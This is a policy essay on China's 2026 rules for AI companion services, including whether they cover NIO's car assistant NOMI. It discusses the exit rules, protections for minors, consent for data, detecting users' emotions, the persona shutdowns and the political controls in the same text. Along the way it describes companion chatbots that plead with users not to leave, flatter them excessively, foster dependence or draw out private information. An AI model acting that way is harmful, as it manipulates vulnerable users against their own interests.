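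Latham & Watkins lists the two-hour reminder among the duties triggered by signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation the reminder is in a separate sentence and applies to every user. Adults can ignore it and continue. In a car it would be harmless and perhaps useful, since the driver would also have been driving for two hours.

Duan and colleagues expect users to be much less likely to become dependent once they know they are talking to a machine. Replika users knew this and still became attached, which counts against that expectation. A pop-up also does little to help someone who already depends on a companion.

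The rule on leaving is stronger. Article 19 says that users must be able to quit through on-screen controls, a spoken command or a keyword. It covers companion-app messages that plead with users to stay, as well as the "one more thing" hook, and it protects adults too. A provider could argue that "I think I'll log off now" is small talk rather than a request to stop, but that argument would be weak because the product is supposed to understand people.

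The Measures ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. For any other service they cover, a child under 14 needs a parent's consent. An assistant that presented itself as a child's big sister would be illegal, but a talking cartoon dog might be allowed with a parent's consent. Providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, with options such as time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

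For older users, the provider must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and answer requests for help. Article 6 also encourages companies to expand into care for children and companionship for older people.

Providers may not pass conversation data to third parties without the user's consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Users can copy or delete their chat records. If the data counts as sensitive personal information, the provider also needs separate consent to train a model on it.

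A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service or adds a related function, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. App stores must check that the provider has done this before they list the app. The assessment covers how the provider detects crises, how long people use the service and how old they are. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, although preventing it is a main purpose of the rules.

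The fines are small. Where other laws set no penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order the provider to stop the service, which is a greater threat to a company than the fines.

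### Flattery, dependence and manipulation

Article 8 forbids providers from using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. The Measures define neither emotional manipulation nor an unreasonable decision. Duan and colleagues read the ban as covering improper pressure to buy or invest. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulative AI, Article 8 doesn't require significant harm, so a car assistant that acted hurt until the car's owner renewed a useless subscription might violate it.

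Another clause of the same article covers excessive catering to users, emotional dependence and damage to users' real relationships, but the translations differ on how these are connected. In City-Yuwa's version, the provider caters to users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their relationships, so an authority would have to show that the catering caused both harms. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the parts with "or", which would make excessive catering an offence by itself. On that reading, a very warm persona would be risky, because the training that made the chatbot warmer in the month-long British trial also made it more sycophantic.

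Article 10 adds that a service must not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction or dependence. NIO has published a goal of "emotional connection and attachment" for NOMI. This is close to the prohibited goals but not clearly one of them, because an owner can be fond of a car's assistant and still prefer the company of friends.

### What changed after the December draft

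On 27 December 2025, the CAC published a draft for comment, which Geopolitechs translated into English. The final text is narrower in several places and stricter in others.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| After two hours | Remind the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time, every two hours |
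| Dependence | Not to be a design objective | Not to be a service goal, and providers may not induce it |
| Users' emotions | Assess their emotions and degree of dependence | Identify safety risks, and act on extreme emotions or dependence |
| Talk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider steps in and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Imitating relatives | Banned for older users | Banned for minors |
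| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive data |

The change on dependence matters because a chatbot may encourage dependence without anyone having designed it to. Under the draft, a company could have argued that dependence was never its objective. The final text also forbids inducing dependence, so that defense would no longer be enough.

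The legal commentaries don't document why the authorities made these changes, but critics had objected to several of the original provisions. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) predicted that the CAC would soften or drop the consent rule, since almost all Chinese AI companies train on conversations with users. They also doubted that it would place such heavy duties on every chatbot, as the draft's broad definition seemed to allow. They relayed the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that someone who has confided in a machine, believing the conversation to be private, may feel worse when a human stranger takes over. A call to an emergency contact, which the final text kept, could have the same effect.

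### Is NOMI a companion or a tool with a manner?

The Measures don't mention cars, speakers or toys, so NIO has to work out from the definition whether they apply to NOMI. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) find the term "emotional interaction" too vague and suggest four features to look for, though a service doesn't need to have all of them.

| Feature | Does NOMI have it? |
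|---|---|
| A continuing exchange with the same user | Yes, often for years |
| Replies shaped by that user's history and preferences | Yes, through its long-term memory |
| Emotional responses that go beyond the task | Sometimes, as when it consoled the couple whose cat had died |
| A main purpose other than getting things done | Doubtful |

The last row of the table gives NIO its best argument. People buy the car to travel, and NOMI mostly finds routes, plays music and explains the controls. Dong and Wang also write that the tone or wording of a single exchange should not decide the matter. By that standard, "I'm sorry the day was hard" counts only as politeness if the assistant then returns to navigation.

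The opposing argument is that NIO sells companionship as well as navigation. NIO said that NOMI's personality would grow through companionship, and thousands of people had conversations with it that lasted over half an hour. Article 2 names companionship and emotional support, and it contains no exception for companions that also do practical tasks, such as finding a charging station. On the wording alone, this argument seems stronger, at least for an owner who regularly talks to NOMI about personal matters.

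Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, has proposed a test that might give a different answer. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, a dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". If NOMI only spoke warmly, the dialogue would meet one criterion and would not count. If NOMI also detected sadness in the driver's voice and changed its replies accordingly, the dialogue would meet all three.

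Hong's proposal was made for the draft and isn't law. But the CAC's standards committee had already invited submissions for a technical standard to accompany the rules. After the rules took effect, the deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards still needed work. A standard could clarify NOMI's position better than the Measures do.

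Duan and colleagues argue that a physical body doesn't necessarily make emotional dependence more likely, and may even leave less to the user's imagination than a voice or text. They cite children's companion toys as a typical physical product with emotional interaction. In their view, such products add a risk of physical harm and a constant presence in private spaces, where sensors can record people who don't notice.

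Smart speakers raise the same question as NOMI. In the Beijing Review magazine article *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, Yang (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her speaker every day for two years. She asks about the weather and what to wear, and she thanks it for the answer. Any tool could handle her questions, yet she says she feels "much more at ease" with the speaker around. Under the law, the speaker would probably be a tool if it were classified only by what it says, but it would be a companion if it were classified by what it has become for Chen, although its maker may have done nothing to encourage this.

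If the Measures do apply to NOMI, NIO would have to show a notice on the screen, ask owners for their age and an emergency contact, offer a mode for minors, and get consent before a child under 14 chats with the assistant. It would also have to stop the assistant from drawing out private information, which Article 8 forbids. Under a strict reading, even having the assistant say "What's wrong? You can tell me" could be legally risky.

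It may also be unclear who the provider is for a car such as NIO's, because carmakers often use other companies' language models. Dong and Wang note that the draft defined a provider but the final text does not, and that neither distinguishes the company that deals with users from the one that supplies the model. They propose giving the supplier fewer duties unless it knew, or should have known, about the risky use. That would leave most of the responsibility with the carmaker.

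### Watching users in order to protect them

A provider must notice dependence or extreme emotions before it can respond to them. The draft explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions. The final text dropped that sentence and often says only what a provider must do when it "discovers" a problem. Providers must still identify safety risks promptly, and the safety assessment examines how they recognise crises, so the rules do not seem to reward companies for not looking. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) states that platforms must detect emotional distress.

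The rules may therefore encourage emotion inference in products that had none. Under Hong's test, a warm assistant could fall outside the Measures if it did not infer users' emotions. But if the Measures cover it for another reason, such as a long personal relationship with its user, it must start checking for signs of distress.

The Measures don't prescribe a method for detecting dependence or crises, and some methods intrude much less than others. A company can look for signs of possible dependence by counting hours of use and conversations at three in the morning, without estimating anyone's mood. These signs are crude, since a long-distance driver may talk to the car for six hours out of boredom. A user's words are usually a better guide to suicidal thoughts than their tone of voice. A carmaker whose cars already have cabin cameras could still cite its duty to detect crises as a reason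 to analyse faces.

Such a system will also raise many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are in real danger. A detector that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other users would find 90 real cases and raise 1,998 false alarms. Only about one alert in 23 would be correct. A false alarm that leads to a kind message does little damage, but one that leads to a phone call to the user's mother may make the user stop confiding in anyone.

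Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University, told Xinhua that systems could give supportive replies to general risks and alert contacts only in more serious cases, which would limit the damage from mistakes. Dong and Wang want providers to do more. Before offering highly immersive functions, providers would assess users' mental condition through questionnaires, behaviour and, where users supply it, medical evidence. They argue that the Measures base special protection only on age, which leaves out adults with a mental illness. They acknowledge the privacy risk and would forbid companies to use the results for commercial profiles or individual pricing.

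The Measures set no such limit on mood readings. They require providers to protect privacy while looking for risks, and they restrict data sharing and the use of data for training. Unlike the EU's rules, they don't require a notice about emotion inference. Under these rules, a car that reminds its driver every two hours how long the conversation has lasted might not have to disclose that it is also checking the driver's voice for sadness.

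### Shutdowns before the first fine

The largest companies closed their custom personas before the authorities had to intervene. Tencent closed those on its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba did the same around 15 July on Doubao and Qwen, the two biggest Chinese chatbots. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security. Users had created personas to be romantic partners or to imitate relatives who had died. All three companies kept their general assistants running.

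If regulators accept that response, companies can keep general assistants with pleasant characters. That is somewhat reassuring for carmakers, because NOMI looks more like Doubao's ordinary chatbot than a virtual boyfriend. But the companies that removed features chose which ones to remove, and their choice doesn't bind the CAC.

The shutdowns hurt some of the people the rules were meant to protect. Fortune (2026) quotes a user named Li, who compared losing a companion to being separated by one's parents and said, "I still miss him." Users of Doubao and Qwen had about ten days' warning. Article 20 requires notice before a service ends but sets no minimum period. A carmaker that switched off an old persona would face the same problem on a smaller scale. The man who named his NOMI after his dead cat, for example, might be upset by the change.

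ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, said only that the app "may" require age verification. A newspaper investigation found that its minor mode left only four characters available, all teachers or tutors. Children could still bypass the checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number. Smaller companion apps also kept running, so some users may have moved to companies with fewer safeguards.

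The early reports describe companies closing services, not regulators imposing penalties. They show that the threat of enforcement can change products quickly, but they can't show whether anyone has become less dependent on AI.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the rules. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that some companies warned rigid requirements would impede innovation. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that the rules address only the surface of the problem and that policymakers should help people who are looking for comfort. Closing a persona is easy for the company, but it leaves the user as lonely as before.

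### Political controls in the same text

The article that bans emotional manipulation begins with a list of political prohibitions. Providers may not generate content that harms the nation's honour or interests, incites subversion, spreads rumours or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that it rejects. Training data must also conform to "socialist core values".

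Singer and Sheehan note that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI already told companies to uphold these values, so the requirement predates the rules on companions. But political controls have a particular effect on companions, which encourage people to speak freely about their lives. A grieving user may want to talk about a banned religious group or a relative who died in a political campaign, and the assistant can offer sympathy only within the limits of official opinion. The provider also has to know the user's age and emergency contact and watch the conversation for risks. The Measures present this monitoring as protection, but users can do little to check what else the provider or the authorities do with the information.

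Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, is more favourable to the idea behind the rules. Xin argues that American state laws treat AI as a neutral tool, leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design. Users' vulnerability is a good reason to protect adults as well as children, but it doesn't follow that the state should choose the values. A rule against assistants pleading with users not to leave works just as well without a rule against historical content the state dislikes.
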